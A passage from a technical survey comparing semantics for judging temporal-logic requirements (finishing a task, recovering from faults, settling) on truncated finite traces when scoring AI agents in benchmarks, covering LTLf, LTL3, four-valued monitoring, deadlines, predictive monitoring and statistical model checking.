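For recover and settle, the weak and strong views each give every system the same answer, so neither can rank them. The weak view can't rank systems on finish either if the evaluator applies it to every episode, because it passes them all. It becomes useful if the evaluator applies it only to the episodes stopped at a limit and lets the others keep their scores. For GPT-6 Sol in *Incident-Arena*, the weak view then gives the upper bound of about 59%, and the strong view gives the 39% that the model scored. For a prohibition such as G *permitted*, the weak view agrees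 with the neutral one, and the strong view fails even an agent that has never touched a forbidden setting.

A pass in the strong view guarantees that every continuation satisfies the formula, and a fail in the weak view guarantees that none does. The reverse does not hold. When a trace ends after one step, every continuation satisfies "X a or X ¬a", but the formula fails in the strong view because the trace has no second step. LTL3 returns true because its verdict depends on the continuations.

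### Repeating the last state forever

Planning researchers more often get a two-valued verdict by extending the finite trace to an infinite one, repeating its last state forever, and then applying ordinary LTL. Bauer and Haslum (2010) studied this rule in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* and explained the reason for it. Classical planning assumes that only the plan's actions change the world, so the world stays as it is once the plan ends.

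Bauer and Haslum proved that, for any formula without a next operator, repeating the last state gives the same verdict as LTLf on every finite trace. Finish, recover and settle contain no next operator, so the two rules give them the same verdicts at cuts 7, 10 and 11. An evaluator who objects that LTLf treats time as stopping at the cut would not change any verdict on these obligations by repeating the last state instead.

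The rules differ once a formula contains X, the "next" operator. Suppose every fault must set off an alarm at the next step, G(¬*ok* → X *alarm*), and the cut falls at step 7, during a fault. LTLf gives a fail because step 8 does not exist. With a weak next, the fault at step 7 would not count as a violation. If step 7 repeats forever, the verdict depends on whether the alarm was already sounding at step 7, although the requirement is about the step after the fault.

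One technical advantage of repetition is that any two formulas equivalent in LTL get the same verdict, because it evaluates every formula on an infinite trace. Programmers can safely rewrite ¬X p as X ¬p. However, repetition also makes some formulas equivalent that LTL distinguishes, including recover and settle.

The assumption that the last state repeats forever suits a robot that stacks blocks in an otherwise empty room, but it suits the web service badly. If the episode is cut at step 7, the assumption implies a permanent outage, but the service recovers at step 8. If the episode is cut at step 10, the assumption implies permanent health, but the next fault occurs at step 11.

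### Who chooses the last step

The verdict on a finite trace depends on where it ends, so it matters who decides that. Aminof, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Synthesis and Verification for LTL on Finite Traces*, study systems that run forever and apply LTLf formulas to their finite beginnings, or prefixes. They define two readings:

- an infinite trace satisfies a formula on *some* prefix if at least one non-empty prefix satisfies it in LTLf;
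- an infinite trace satisfies a formula on *every* prefix if all of them do.

The first reading corresponds to giving the agent a "stop" button, and the second to giving the button to the environment. (Aminof and colleagues also mention two more conventional ways to get finite traces. One is to fix the length in advance, as a horizon does. The other is to use systems that always reach a final state.)

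If the agent controls the button, finish keeps its ordinary meaning, because the agent can wait until *done* holds and then stop. Recover and settle become almost trivial, because each requires only that the service be healthy at some moment, and in the running example it is healthy at step 1. If the environment controls the button, it can stop at any step, so recover and settle require *ok* at every step, even though they were meant to allow for faults. Finish becomes absurd, because the environment can stop after the first step, so the upgrade must be in place from the start.

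Aminof and colleagues give an example in which the agent's button makes a requirement and its opposite both certain. Someone flips a fair coin repeatedly, and the coin shows heads at the start. "The coin always shows heads" is true of the prefix that contains only the first step, so it holds on some prefix with probability 1. So does "the coin eventually shows tails", because tails almost surely turns up. Both results are correct because the definition allows a different stopping point for each formula.

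This matters for agents that may declare their own work finished, because they can do so at the first moment when everything looks healthy. An evaluator who applied LTLf to the trace up to the declaration could therefore have passed the agent on settle in the 782 *Incident-Arena* failures where the agent's change did not last. The benchmark detected these failures because it kept testing the system after the agent had stopped.

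Two more ways of counting prefixes restore the difference between recovering and settling. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) defines LTLf+, a logic for infinite traces in which a finite-trace formula can be required to hold on some prefix, every prefix, infinitely many prefixes, or all but finitely many. The service recovers from every fault if the formula "*ok* holds at the last step" is true on infinitely many prefixes, and it settles if the formula is true on all but finitely many. LTLf+ can express everything that LTL can, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) gave the first procedure for translating any LTL formula into LTLf+.

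This helps people who design controllers, because the checks on prefixes need only simple automata, but it doesn't help to judge a cut episode. A twelve-step trace has twelve prefixes, eight of which end with the service healthy. That isn't enough to determine whether "infinitely many" or "all but finitely many" prefixes would end that way if the trace continued forever.

### When the finite and infinite readings agree

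For some formulas, an evaluator can use LTLf and still learn something about what happens after the cut. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, identified two large classes of these formulas by their form. In both, negation applies only to labels, and the parts may be joined by "and" or "or".

If a formula's only temporal operators are U and F, a finite trace satisfies it exactly when every infinite continuation does, so a pass is final. Finish is such a formula, so its LTLf pass is the same as a verdict of true in LTL3, and only a fail could change if the episode continued.

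Some formulas have no temporal operators except G and related operators, which require something to hold either forever or until a release condition occurs. A finite trace satisfies such a formula exactly when at least one infinite continuation of the trace does, so a fail is final. If a trace fails G *permitted* under LTLf, the agent has already broken the rule. A pass means only that the agent hasn't broken it yet.

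The recover and settle obligations each nest one of the operators F and G inside the other, and they belong to neither class. One more step can turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass, which is why their verdicts flipped so often in the example.

De Giacomo and colleagues studied traces that really do end. They pad each trace with a special event, *end*, that repeats forever after the last step while all other labels are false. They call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if it always has the same truth value under ordinary LTL on the padded trace as under LTLf on the original finite trace. Existing LTL tools can check such a formula correctly without modifying it. To test for this property, they mechanically translate the formula so that each temporal operator is restricted to the steps before *end*. The formula is insensitive exactly when it and its translation are equivalent on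 all padded traces. They ran this test with a standard model checker on 18 Declare patterns, and all passed except the one with the faulty next operator.

Repeating the last state suits labels that describe the world. When labels name actions, padding with *end* is a better fit, because repeating a final deployment, for example, would mean assuming that the agent goes on deploying forever.

Whether a formula passes the test can depend on the choice of labels. G(*fault* → F *ok*), "every fault is eventually followed by recovery", passes because *fault* is false throughout the padding and so creates no new obligations. G(¬*ok* → F *ok*) does not pass, because *ok* is also false throughout the padding. An ordinary LTL tool would therefore report an unrecovered fault in every episode, including those that ended with the service healthy. A recovery requirement written for such a tool needs a separate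 label for faults. The settle pattern is sensitive with either label, since F G *ok* fails on every padded trace and F G ¬*fault* passes on every one, even when the episode ended in a fault.

### Which process has ended

LTLf is the right logic when nothing after the last step matters to the requirement. A plan is a finite list of actions, and its goal concerns what those actions achieve. An insurance claim workflow ends when the claim is closed, and in Declare, every process is assumed to terminate eventually. For such plans and workflows, "eventually" means "before the end". It means the same for a task with a deadline, because the requirement sets the end.

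Workflow software uses the verdict to decide whether a running process may end, rather than to score it. A Declare engine evaluates the constraints on the trace so far. At cut 7 of the example, it would report that the upgrade and the recovery are still pending and would not let the run close. A benchmark that stops there and records a fail applies the same formula, but ends the run before the formula permits it.

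LTLf is poorly suited to describing a system that keeps running after the evaluator stops watching. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* gives the example of a planning domain, the environment in which an agent acts, which has to keep responding to actions forever. A server and a patrol robot are similar. The last step in these cases is just the point where the recording stopped, and LTLf makes that arbitrary cutoff part of the requirement.

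Cases are hard when one process ends and another continues. If an agent voluntarily stops with the work unfinished, as in most of the incomplete *BABA-Bench* runs, failing it on finish under LTLf is correct. But when an agent repairs a service and ends its episode, the service keeps running. If the agent is only required to hand over a working system, "*ok* at the last step" is a fair reading of the requirement, and it does no harm that recover and settle collapse into the same condition. But if the repair has to last, the relevant trace is the service's, which has barely begun when the agent's episode ends.

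## Provisional verdicts and the semantics compared

LTL3 never gives a verdict on recover or settle. LTLf always gives one, but the next step may reverse it. In 2008, Bauer and colleagues combined the two logics in RV-LTL, also called LTL4, which has the verdicts true, presumably true, presumably false and false. RV-LTL keeps LTL3's verdict when it is true or false. When LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL gives "presumably true" if the trace satisfies the formula under LTLf and "presumably false" if it does not. One can compute the verdict by running an LTL3 monitor and an LTLf monitor side by side on the trace.

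Bauer and colleagues chose four values because they wanted a logic to meet four conditions:

- X p is true only if there is a next step at which p holds, unless p is true of every trace.
- A formula and its negation always get different, opposite verdicts.
- The logic gives true or false only when no continuation could lead to another answer (impartiality).
- It gives true or false as soon as all continuations agree (anticipation).

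LTL3 fails the second condition, since the negation of an inconclusive formula is also inconclusive. LTLf fails the last two. RV-LTL meets all four, because "presumably true" and "presumably false" are opposites and neither is a final answer. However, it shares with LTLf the drawback that ¬X p and X ¬p can get different verdicts at the last step.

In the web service's trace, finish is presumably false up to step 8 and true from step 9. It can never be presumably true, because an LTLf pass on finish is already final. Amjad and colleagues note that this holds for every requirement that a finite trace can always confirm when it is met. For safety properties such as G *permitted*, the only possible presumption is "presumably true". For both kinds, the presumption means the same as "inconclusive". The 317 episodes of *Incident-Arena* that ran out of time or steps without a repair would all be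 presumably false, which would give an evaluator no new information.

Four values do help with some mixed requirements, such as the earlier example of a service that may stay on its main server forever but may use its backup only until an upgrade arrives. While no upgrade arrives, RV-LTL gives "presumably true" for a service that stays on the main server and "presumably false" for one that stays on the backup. Both presumptions are correct, whereas LTL3 is inconclusive for both.

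### Recover and settle depend on the last step

For recover and settle, the four-valued verdict is always a presumption taken from LTLf. Both are presumably true if the service is healthy at the cut and presumably false otherwise, and the presumption can change at every step.

Bauer and colleagues defended this behaviour using the requirement that a system eventually acknowledge every request. If a trace ends with every request acknowledged, only future requests remain to be served, so they would call the requirement probably satisfied. If a request is still open, they would call it likely to remain unsatisfied. Each statement correctly describes what the system still has to do, but also makes a forecast that the definition doesn't support. For example, a service that has recovered from each of a hundred faults within one step is still judged "presumably false" during the hundred-and-first.

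Amjad and colleagues make the same criticism with a light that flashes on and off forever. The light satisfies the requirement to be on infinitely often, but that requirement is presumably false whenever the observation stops while the light is off. They call the use of LTLf here ad hoc, since LTLf is a logic of completed traces.

A presumption can also be wrong at every step. Under LTLf, no finite trace satisfies the patrol robot's requirement to keep returning to rooms A and B, so a robot that patrols perfectly is presumably failing for as long as anyone watches. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider point out the opposite error, where RV-LTL gives "presumably true" after every prefix of a behaviour that violates the requirement. This happens if a service must settle on either its main server or its backup, F G *main* ∨ F G *backup*, but instead switches between them forever. LTLf counts the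 service as settled on whichever server is in use at the cut. Morgenstern and colleagues propose different truth values for such requirements, designed so that the verdicts on growing prefixes converge to the verdict on the infinite behaviour, but an evaluator with one cut trace has only a single point of that sequence.

*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* avoids reversals by breaking a requirement into degrees. For G *ok*, its robust logic tracks whether the service is ok always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. From step 3 of the example, the answers are no, unknown, unknown and yes, and no later step can change the "no" or the "yes". But the two unknowns are the settle and recover requirements. Although all the formulas in Bauer and colleagues' collection count as monitorable under this logic, that overstates the gain over LTL3, because the only degree of G F *ok* that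 a finite trace can ever decide is whether the service was healthy at least once.

### "Currently" instead of "presumably"

Research on business processes uses the same four verdicts under different names. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, classify a formula as permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. "Currently satisfied" means that the trace so far satisfies the formula under LTLf but some finite extension of it would not. For recover and settle, this wording is more accurate than Bauer and colleagues' because it describes the record without predicting how it will continue.

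The definition also differs in substance because it considers only finite continuations. Under it, for example, the patrol robot's requirement is permanently violated from the first step. Winkler and colleagues say that every LTLf formula is monitorable in this setting, but recover still never gets a final verdict, because at any cut one more faulty step would violate it and one more healthy step would satisfy it. Its status is always either "currently satisfied" or "currently violated".

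Their method rewrites the formula twice after each state, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. The first result shows whether the trace satisfies the formula now, and the second shows whether a continuation could change that. For recover at cut 7, the first rewriting gives false because the service is down. The second gives F *ok* ∧ R, where R is the recover formula. Some continuation can satisfy this, so recover is currently violated. In their experiments on formulas without arithmetic, this method handled 18% more cases than the usual method, which builds a complete automaton in advance and ran out of time on large formulas. The automaton was about twice as fast on the cases both methods handled.

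### Predicting from earlier waits

A real forecast has to use more of the trace than its last step. Bartocci and colleagues (2018) proposed a counting semantics for this purpose. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, it compares how long a continuation would have to be to satisfy the formula with how long one would have to be to violate it. The five possible verdicts are satisfied, presumably satisfied, inconclusive, presumably violated and violated.

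The number of further steps that could settle an obligation would, on its own, be a poor guide to whether the agent will meet it. At cut 7, one more step could complete the upgrade and no finite continuation could rule it out, but both would also be true if the agent had done nothing. The waits already in the record are a better guide. A simple rule would be to predict that an open obligation will be met as long as the current wait is no longer than the longest wait that ended in success.

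In the example, the service failed at step 3 and recovered at step 5, a wait of two steps. At cut 7 it has just failed again, so the rule predicts recovery by step 9, and the service recovers at step 8. At cut 10 no fault is open. At cut 11 the longest wait is still two steps, so the rule predicts recovery by step 13, and the service recovers at step 12. The forecast for recovery is favourable at all three cuts, whereas RV-LTL's presumption changes twice.

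At steps 3 and 4, the rule has no completed outage to compare against. It also depends on the longest wait so far being typical of the longest wait to come. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) studies monitors that report the maximum response time seen so far, and observes that the true maximum can only be greater. If the fault at step 11 had lasted until the service recovered at step 15, the outage would have been longer than any before it from step 13, and the rule would have predicted failure two steps before the recovery.

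The rule is of little use for the other two obligations. The upgrade happens only once, so the trace contains no earlier wait for it, as with most tasks that agents have to finish. Waits from other episodes could be used instead, but only if those episodes are comparable. For settle, the length of time the service stays healthy can mislead. At cut 10 it has been healthy for three steps, longer than either earlier healthy stretch, but it fails at the next step.

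A forecast is unnecessary if the requirement concerns a proportion of faults. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (Medhat, Joshi and colleagues, 2014) uses "counting" in this other sense. Its formulas can require, for example, that a program close at least half of the files it opens, and it adds the verdicts "currently true" and "currently false" for whether the trace meets the proportion so far. Suppose at least half of all outages must end in recovery. The web service has recovered from one of two outages at cut 7, two of two at cut 10 and two of three at cut 11, so the requirement is currently true at each cut. One badly timed fault matters less as the number of faults grows, which makes such a requirement much less sensitive to the horizon than recover. But it is a different requirement, and an evaluator should adopt it only if an occasional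 permanent outage would be acceptable.

### Subjective LTL and the end of the trace

So far, every label has been known to be true or false, but an agent that relies on cameras or other noisy sensors may be unsure whether a label held even at a step it observed. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) replaces each label with an opinion, which divides a total weight of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formula gives belief r/(r + s + 2), disbelief s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty 2/(r + s + 2). By cut 10 the web service has been healthy at seven steps and faulty at three, so the opinion that it is healthy has belief 7/12, disbelief 3/12 and uncertainty 2/12.

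Subjective LTL evaluates F ("eventually") and G ("always") by merging the opinions from successive steps with a rule the user chooses. Evaluation stops early once the accumulated evidence is strong enough to count as satisfaction for F or refutation for G. Otherwise, it reaches the last step and needs a value for the missing next one. F uses strong next, which gives that step complete disbelief, while G uses weak next, which gives it complete uncertainty. An unmet "eventually" is therefore judged a violation, while an unbroken "always" remains undecided.

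Herd and colleagues justify the first value by its agreement with finite-trace LTL, and say the second can be read as meaning that no further information is available after the end. But that is equally true for "eventually", and finite-trace LTL would make weak next true at the last step, not uncertain. The two values rest on opposite assumptions about the last step. If the trace is complete, the unmet "eventually" is violated and the unbroken "always" is satisfied, but if the horizon cut the trace off, both are open.

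The asymmetry also means that the two operators are no longer duals. In LTLf, "not always ok" is equivalent to "eventually not ok". In Subjective LTL, negating complete uncertainty still gives complete uncertainty, so at the last step ¬N p is uncertain while X ¬p is violated.

The choice is hard to justify for scoring a truncated episode, because it penalises an agent for a task left open but not for a prohibition left open. Assigning complete uncertainty to both would be consistent and would match LTL3. One could still defend the choice as caution, since it gives neither operator credit for an unobserved future. In a vehicle that must eventually stop for an obstacle, treating a missing stop as a violation may be the safer error.

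The effect on results can be large. Under cumulative fusion, the rule for merging independent evidence, complete disbelief overrides any opinion that still contains some uncertainty, while complete uncertainty leaves the other opinion unchanged. In one of Herd and colleagues' 80-step synthetic traces, belief in an obstacle crosses the 0.8 threshold at step 55 under this rule. With a horizon of 50 steps, "eventually an obstacle" would have ended in complete disbelief.

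Their second trace concerns "always safe" and contains a brief drop in confidence. Under two merging rules the evidence never refutes the formula, and they call it satisfied, although the monitor they outline would report "inconclusive". Under a third merging rule, the same trace refutes the formula. An evaluator who adopts Subjective LTL therefore has to justify the merging rule and the threshold as well as the treatment of the last step.

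### The rules side by side

The table applies six of the rules to the web service. "Repetition" means repeating the last state forever.

| Obligation and cut | LTL3 | LTLf | Weak view | Strong view | Repetition | Four-valued LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish, 7 | inconclusive | fail | pass | fail | fail | presumably false |
| Finish, 10 | true | pass | pass | pass | pass | true |
| Finish, 11 | true | pass | pass | pass | pass | true |
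| Recover, 7 | inconclusive | fail | pass | fail | fail | presumably false |
| Recover, 10 | inconclusive | pass | pass | fail | pass | presumably true |
| Recover, 11 | inconclusive | fail | pass | fail | fail | presumably false |
| Settle, 7 | inconclusive | fail | pass | fail | fail | presumably false |
| Settle, 10 | inconclusive | pass | pass | fail | pass | presumably true |
| Settle, 11 | inconclusive | fail | pass | fail | fail | presumably false |

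The four-valued column would match the LTLf and repetition columns if the evaluator counted "presumably true" as a pass and "presumably false" as a fail. A benchmark that uses four-valued monitoring but publishes only a pass rate therefore gives the same results as LTLf for these obligations. The extra verdicts are useful only if the benchmark reports them separately.

No rule in the table can turn a pass on finish into a fail as the horizon grows. The verdicts of LTLf and repetition, and the presumptions of four-valued LTL, can change in either direction at every step for recover and settle. LTL3's verdicts can only become more definite.

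For any formula, a pass in the strong view and a fail in the weak view are final. If an evaluator extends the same episodes, the pass rate therefore cannot fall in the strong view or rise in the weak view. For example, an agent that first touches a forbidden setting at step 20 passes G *permitted* in the weak view at step 19 and fails it from step 20 on.

These differences come from what each rule assumes about the steps after the cut. LTL3 allows any further steps, LTLf assumes that there are none, and repetition assumes that nothing changes. The weak view assumes that the system will meet all its outstanding obligations, and the strong view assumes that it will meet none. Four-valued LTL uses LTLf's assumption for its presumptive verdicts. A forecast based on earlier waits assumes that the system will keep behaving as it has so far. The recorded trace can support or undermine only the last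 of these assumptions.

An evaluator unwilling to make any of them can still report the pass rates under the weak and strong views as bounds. For finish, the gap between the bounds narrows as more agents complete the task, but for recover and settle it stays at 100 percentage points however long the episodes run.

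## Deciding by a deadline or by knowledge of the system

An evaluator can get firmer verdicts on recover and settle in two ways. One is to add a deadline to the requirement, so that a finite trace can show whether the system met it. The other is to use knowledge of the system to rule out some of the continuations that LTL3 treats as possible.

### Recovery within k steps

F≤k p means "p holds now or at one of the next k steps". The bounded version of recover is G(¬*ok* → F≤k *ok*), which means that whenever the service is not ok, it is ok again at most k steps later. A fault at step i must therefore end by step i + k. If it doesn't, the formula is violated no matter what happens later.

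The table applies this to the web service with the cut at step 11.

| Faulty step | Next healthy step | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | missed at step 4 | met |
| 4 | 5 | met | met |
| 7 | 8 | met | met |
| 11 | after the cut | open until step 12 | open until step 13 |

With k = 1, the service violates the requirement at step 4, and LTL3's verdict is false from then on. With k = 2, the service has met every deadline so far, but the fault at step 11 is still open. The verdict on the whole requirement is inconclusive at cuts 7, 10 and 11, because a later fault could always last too long. Bounded recovery is thus a safety property, so an episode can show that the service violated it but never that the service will always satisfy it.

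An evaluator can still score the individual faults. If the episode is cut at step n, the result for a fault at step i is certain to be known when i + k ≤ n. Faults in the last k steps may still be open. The evaluator can either exclude those faults from the score or extend the episode until k steps after the last fault. Extending the episode works well when the benchmark injects the faults, since it can stop injecting them k steps before the end. If faults arise on their own, a new one may occur during the extra steps.

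Leaving faults out is fair only if the evaluator leaves out *all* faults in the last k steps, including those that have already ended. The deadlines for these faults have not passed by the cut, so the only known results are successes. Suppose an evaluator sees ten separate faults. Eight came early enough for their deadlines to pass before the cut, and the service met the deadline for four of them. Of the two in the last k steps, one has ended and one is still open. Leaving out both gives a success rate of 4/8, or 50%, but leaving out only the open one gives 5/9, or 56%.

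The same rule works for traces with timestamps. Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to operators such as "eventually". Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019) extended the weak, neutral and strong views to this logic in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*. They define a formula's future reach, an upper estimate of how far ahead one must look to know whether the formula is true now. "Ok within 5 minutes" has a reach of 5 minutes, and "within 5 minutes, ok for the next 10" has a reach of 15. They proved that if the trace extends at least that far past a given moment, all three views give the same result for the formula at that moment.

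In a one-hour episode with a five-minute limit on repairs, the three views therefore agree on every fault up to minute 55. A fault at minute 58 that is still open at the end passes in the weak view and fails in the other two. In this logic the trace ends at its last recorded event, not when the evaluator stops watching. If a log records only changes, and the last change came at minute 57, the evaluator should add a closing entry at minute 60 so that the last three minutes count.

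Settle needs two numbers, the step by which the healthy stretch must begin and the number of steps it must last. Suppose a healthy stretch of d steps must begin by step 8. With d = 3, the verdict is true at step 10, because the service is healthy at steps 8 to 10. With d = 4, the verdict is false at step 11, because the service fails at that step. Both versions are inconclusive at cut 7, but they always have a verdict by step 7 + d.

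### Where the deadline comes from

Changing k from 1 to 2, or d from 3 to 4, reverses the result on the same trace. A deadline is therefore still an arbitrary choice, but it is stated in the requirement, where readers can see it and disagree with it. It also holds every fault to the same time limit. With a horizon of 12 steps and no deadline, a fault at step 3 has nine more steps to end, while a fault at step 11 has only one.

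The best basis for k is the harm that waiting causes. In *ProbGuard*, a monitoring system for AI agents, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, because the pot may boil dry. They also use traffic rules with deadlines counted in steps of a tenth of a second. A car must start moving within 100 steps when the light is green and the way is clear, and it must stop within two steps when it is critically close to a red light.

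Deadlines are harder to defend if they come from the evaluation itself. If an evaluator sets the deadline k to the longest recovery time observed in the system under test, every completed recovery automatically passes. *SRE-Marathon* removes its faults at scheduled times, which also act as deadlines, but these times may not match how long a real user could tolerate a fault.

A monitor can check a deadline with a countdown, but off-by-one errors are easy to make. Wang and colleagues start a counter at k when a fault begins, lower it at each faulty step, and report a violation if the service is still faulty at the step after the counter reaches zero. For the fault at step 3 with k = 1, the counter is 1 at step 3 and 0 at step 4. The service is healthy at step 5, so the monitor reports nothing, even though the service was still faulty at its deadline, step 4. Starting the counter at k − 1 fixes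 this. The extra step hardly matters for a ten-second limit, but it lengthens the two-step limit at a red light by half.

A deadline also discards information. A service that always recovers in exactly three steps satisfies the original requirement but misses a two-step deadline at every fault, so it gets the same result as a service that never recovers. Bounded settle ignores everything after the required stretch, so the version with d = 3 still passes at cut 11, when the service is down. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system would ever recover needs a different test.

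### Predictive monitoring

If the requirement has to stay as it is, the evaluator can use a model of the system. Predictive monitoring uses the same three verdicts as LTL3 but checks only the continuations that the model allows.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applied this to a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store by driving between waypoints and measuring radiation. In the model, a high reading always sends the rover back to the entrance, where it aborts the mission. One monitored requirement, that the rover eventually completes its mission, has the same form as finish. In one run with a high reading, the monitor returned false at event 9, two events before the rover reported that it was aborting. LTL3 could never return false here, because it also counts continuations in which the rover ignores the radiation and carries on.

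The largest gain in the rover tests was eight events, measured against the end of the mission, for the requirement to visit all five waypoints in a normal mission. The monitor returned true when the rover reached the last waypoint. This gain doesn't depend on the model, because LTL3 would have returned true at the same point.

These verdicts are reliable only if the model is accurate. Ferrando and colleagues therefore check every event against the model first, and if the rover does something the model doesn't allow, the monitor returns a separate verdict, "rejected". This means the assumptions behind the predictions have failed, not that the rover has violated the requirement. But the check can only catch departures from the model that have already happened. Suppose a model of the web service includes a watchdog program that always restarts the service within two steps. The verdict on Recover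 is then true before the first step, and the episode tests only whether the service has behaved like the model so far.

Computation time is another limit. In tests on artificial models, prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds per event with 10 states but over 700 milliseconds with 200 states, plus more than six minutes of preparation.

### Loops in deterministic systems

An evaluator without a complete model of the system can sometimes still prove that an obligation will never be met. Suppose the agent and its environment are both deterministic, so that their combined state at one step fixes their state at the next. If the state at step j is the same as at an earlier step i, the steps from i to j − 1 will repeat forever. If none of those steps meets the obligation, no later step will.

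A loop like this decides all three obligations. If *done* has not held by step j, it never will. The service satisfies recover if *ok* holds at some step of the loop, and settle if *ok* holds at every step of it. An evaluator who finds a loop can stop the episode and record a definite pass or fail.

The proof requires the full state to repeat, including the agent's memory and anything in the environment that affects what happens next, so matching labels are not enough. In the web service's trace, steps 1 and 2 have the same labels because the service is healthy and the upgrade is not in place at both. If the full state had repeated, the service would stay healthy forever, but it fails at step 3. *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* describes the same problem in systems where one component is a black box. The visible part may go around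 a loop three times before the hidden component makes it leave.

### Random systems with a known minimum probability

In a random system, returning to the same state proves much less, because the system may do something different next time. But many returns are evidence that it is stuck. Statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a random system satisfies a formula by sampling runs, can quantify that evidence.

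The usual model is a Markov chain with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A bottom strongly connected component, called a closed set here, is a set of states that a run can't leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a closed set and then visits every state in it infinitely often. An evaluator who knows which closed set a run has entered can therefore decide recover and settle just as for a loop. Recover is met if at least one state in the set is healthy, and settle is met if all of them are. Finish will never be met if *done* has not held yet and holds in no state of the set.

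It is hard to tell from a finite run that a set of states is closed, because the set may have an exit that the run hasn't taken yet. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) solves this by assuming a known lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If the set has an exit, at least one of its states leads out with probability p_min or more. The chance of visiting that state k times without leaving is at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.01 and 500 visits to each state, this bound is about 0.7%.

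A run may also appear stuck in several sets, one after another, and each gives the evaluator a new chance to be wrong. Daca and colleagues therefore demand more visits each time. For the i-th set, the required number is

k_i = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min)),

where δ is the total error the evaluator will accept. This makes the error for the i-th set at most δ/2^i, and these errors add up to at most δ. With δ and p_min both at 0.01, the first set needs 528 visits to each state, and each later set needs about 69 more.

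Repeating this over many runs gives an estimate of the probability that the system satisfies the formula. For finish, stopping early can lower the expected success rate by up to δ but cannot raise it, because the method counts a success only after observing it. For LTL formulas in general, including recover and settle, the expected rate can be off by up to δ in either direction. Sampling error adds to this error, but more runs reduce it.

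The method doesn't need to know how many states there are. On one benchmark model with about 1.7 quadrillion states, it took 31 seconds and about 1,070 runs. But large closed sets slow it down because the run has to visit every state in them many times. On a model with a closed set of more than half a million states, the method took 3.4 seconds to check whether a run reaches a goal, since it could stop at the goal, but it hit the 15-minute limit on a more complex LTL formula.

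A small system can also need very long runs. Daca and colleagues tested a 41-state chain that needed runs averaging about 2.2 million steps. Their own method timed out. An older method, which stops each run with a fixed probability at every step, gave the wrong answer when that probability was one in a thousand. Its runs were about a thousand steps long, so almost none got far enough.

### What finite samples cannot guarantee

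Without a lower bound like p_min, no number of samples is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied when an algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy for an LTL formula by acting in an unknown environment. The algorithm must succeed with any desired probability, in every environment, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the environment's unknown transition probabilities. They proved this is possible exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace decide whether the formula holds.

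Their main example has the same form as finish: eventually reach state h. The agent starts in state g and has two actions. One leads to h with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g. The other leads with probability p to a dead end, q. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and it learns nothing until it leaves g for the first time. The chance that it is still in g after N tries is (1 − p)^N, and until then it can only guess. To keep the probability of failure below δ, the algorithm needs at least

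N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 10%, this is 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be arbitrarily small, no fixed N works for every environment. In their experiments, existing learning algorithms also needed many more samples as p fell.

This is compatible with Daca and colleagues' result, because a known p_min gives an upper bound on N. Yang and colleagues list such prior knowledge as one way around their theorem. Another is to accept whatever guarantee the samples support, which may be none.

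The theorem is about learning a policy, but the example also applies to scoring an existing agent. Suppose the agent always takes the first action. In one environment it eventually succeeds with probability 1, and in the other it never does. As long as the agent has stayed in g, the records from the two environments are identical.

For the same reason, giving each fault a deadline of k steps doesn't make recovery finitary. The requirement still covers all future faults, and Yang and colleagues show that "never reach q" is as hard to learn as "eventually reach h". Restricting the requirement to faults in the first m steps does make it finitary, because every fault can be judged by step m + k. This is the same as leaving out the faults in the last k steps.

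Many learning methods avoid the problem by training on an approximation of the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that the best policy for such an approximation is also best for the real formula only in a limit that training never reaches. A good score on the approximation therefore does not prove that the agent will eventually do what the formula requires.

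### Do the assumptions hold for language-model agents?

Loop proofs need a deterministic agent whose full state can repeat, and most language-model agents meet neither condition. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix real software bugs. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, didn't make the results repeatable. One agent's success rate at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs of the same benchmark. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests were enough to make runs differ, often within the first few percent of their text.

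The full state didn't repeat either, because the agents in the study kept their entire history in the model's input and added to it at every step. An agent that runs the same failing command ten times looks stuck, but its input is different each time, and it may react to the ten failures by trying something else. The method of Daca and colleagues also can't be applied directly, because it needs hundreds of visits to each state, and an agent whose history keeps growing visits each state at most once. An agent that summarises or discards old history could in principle return to an earlier state, but Bjarnason and colleagues did not test such agents.

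A useful value of p_min is also hard to find. Suppose every word fragment a model picks has a probability of at least 1%. A command of 20 fragments could still have a probability as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and no evaluator can wait for enough visits to rule out something so rare. The environment's transition probabilities may also change, for example when a live service gets new traffic or a new software version, but a Markov chain requires them to stay fixed.

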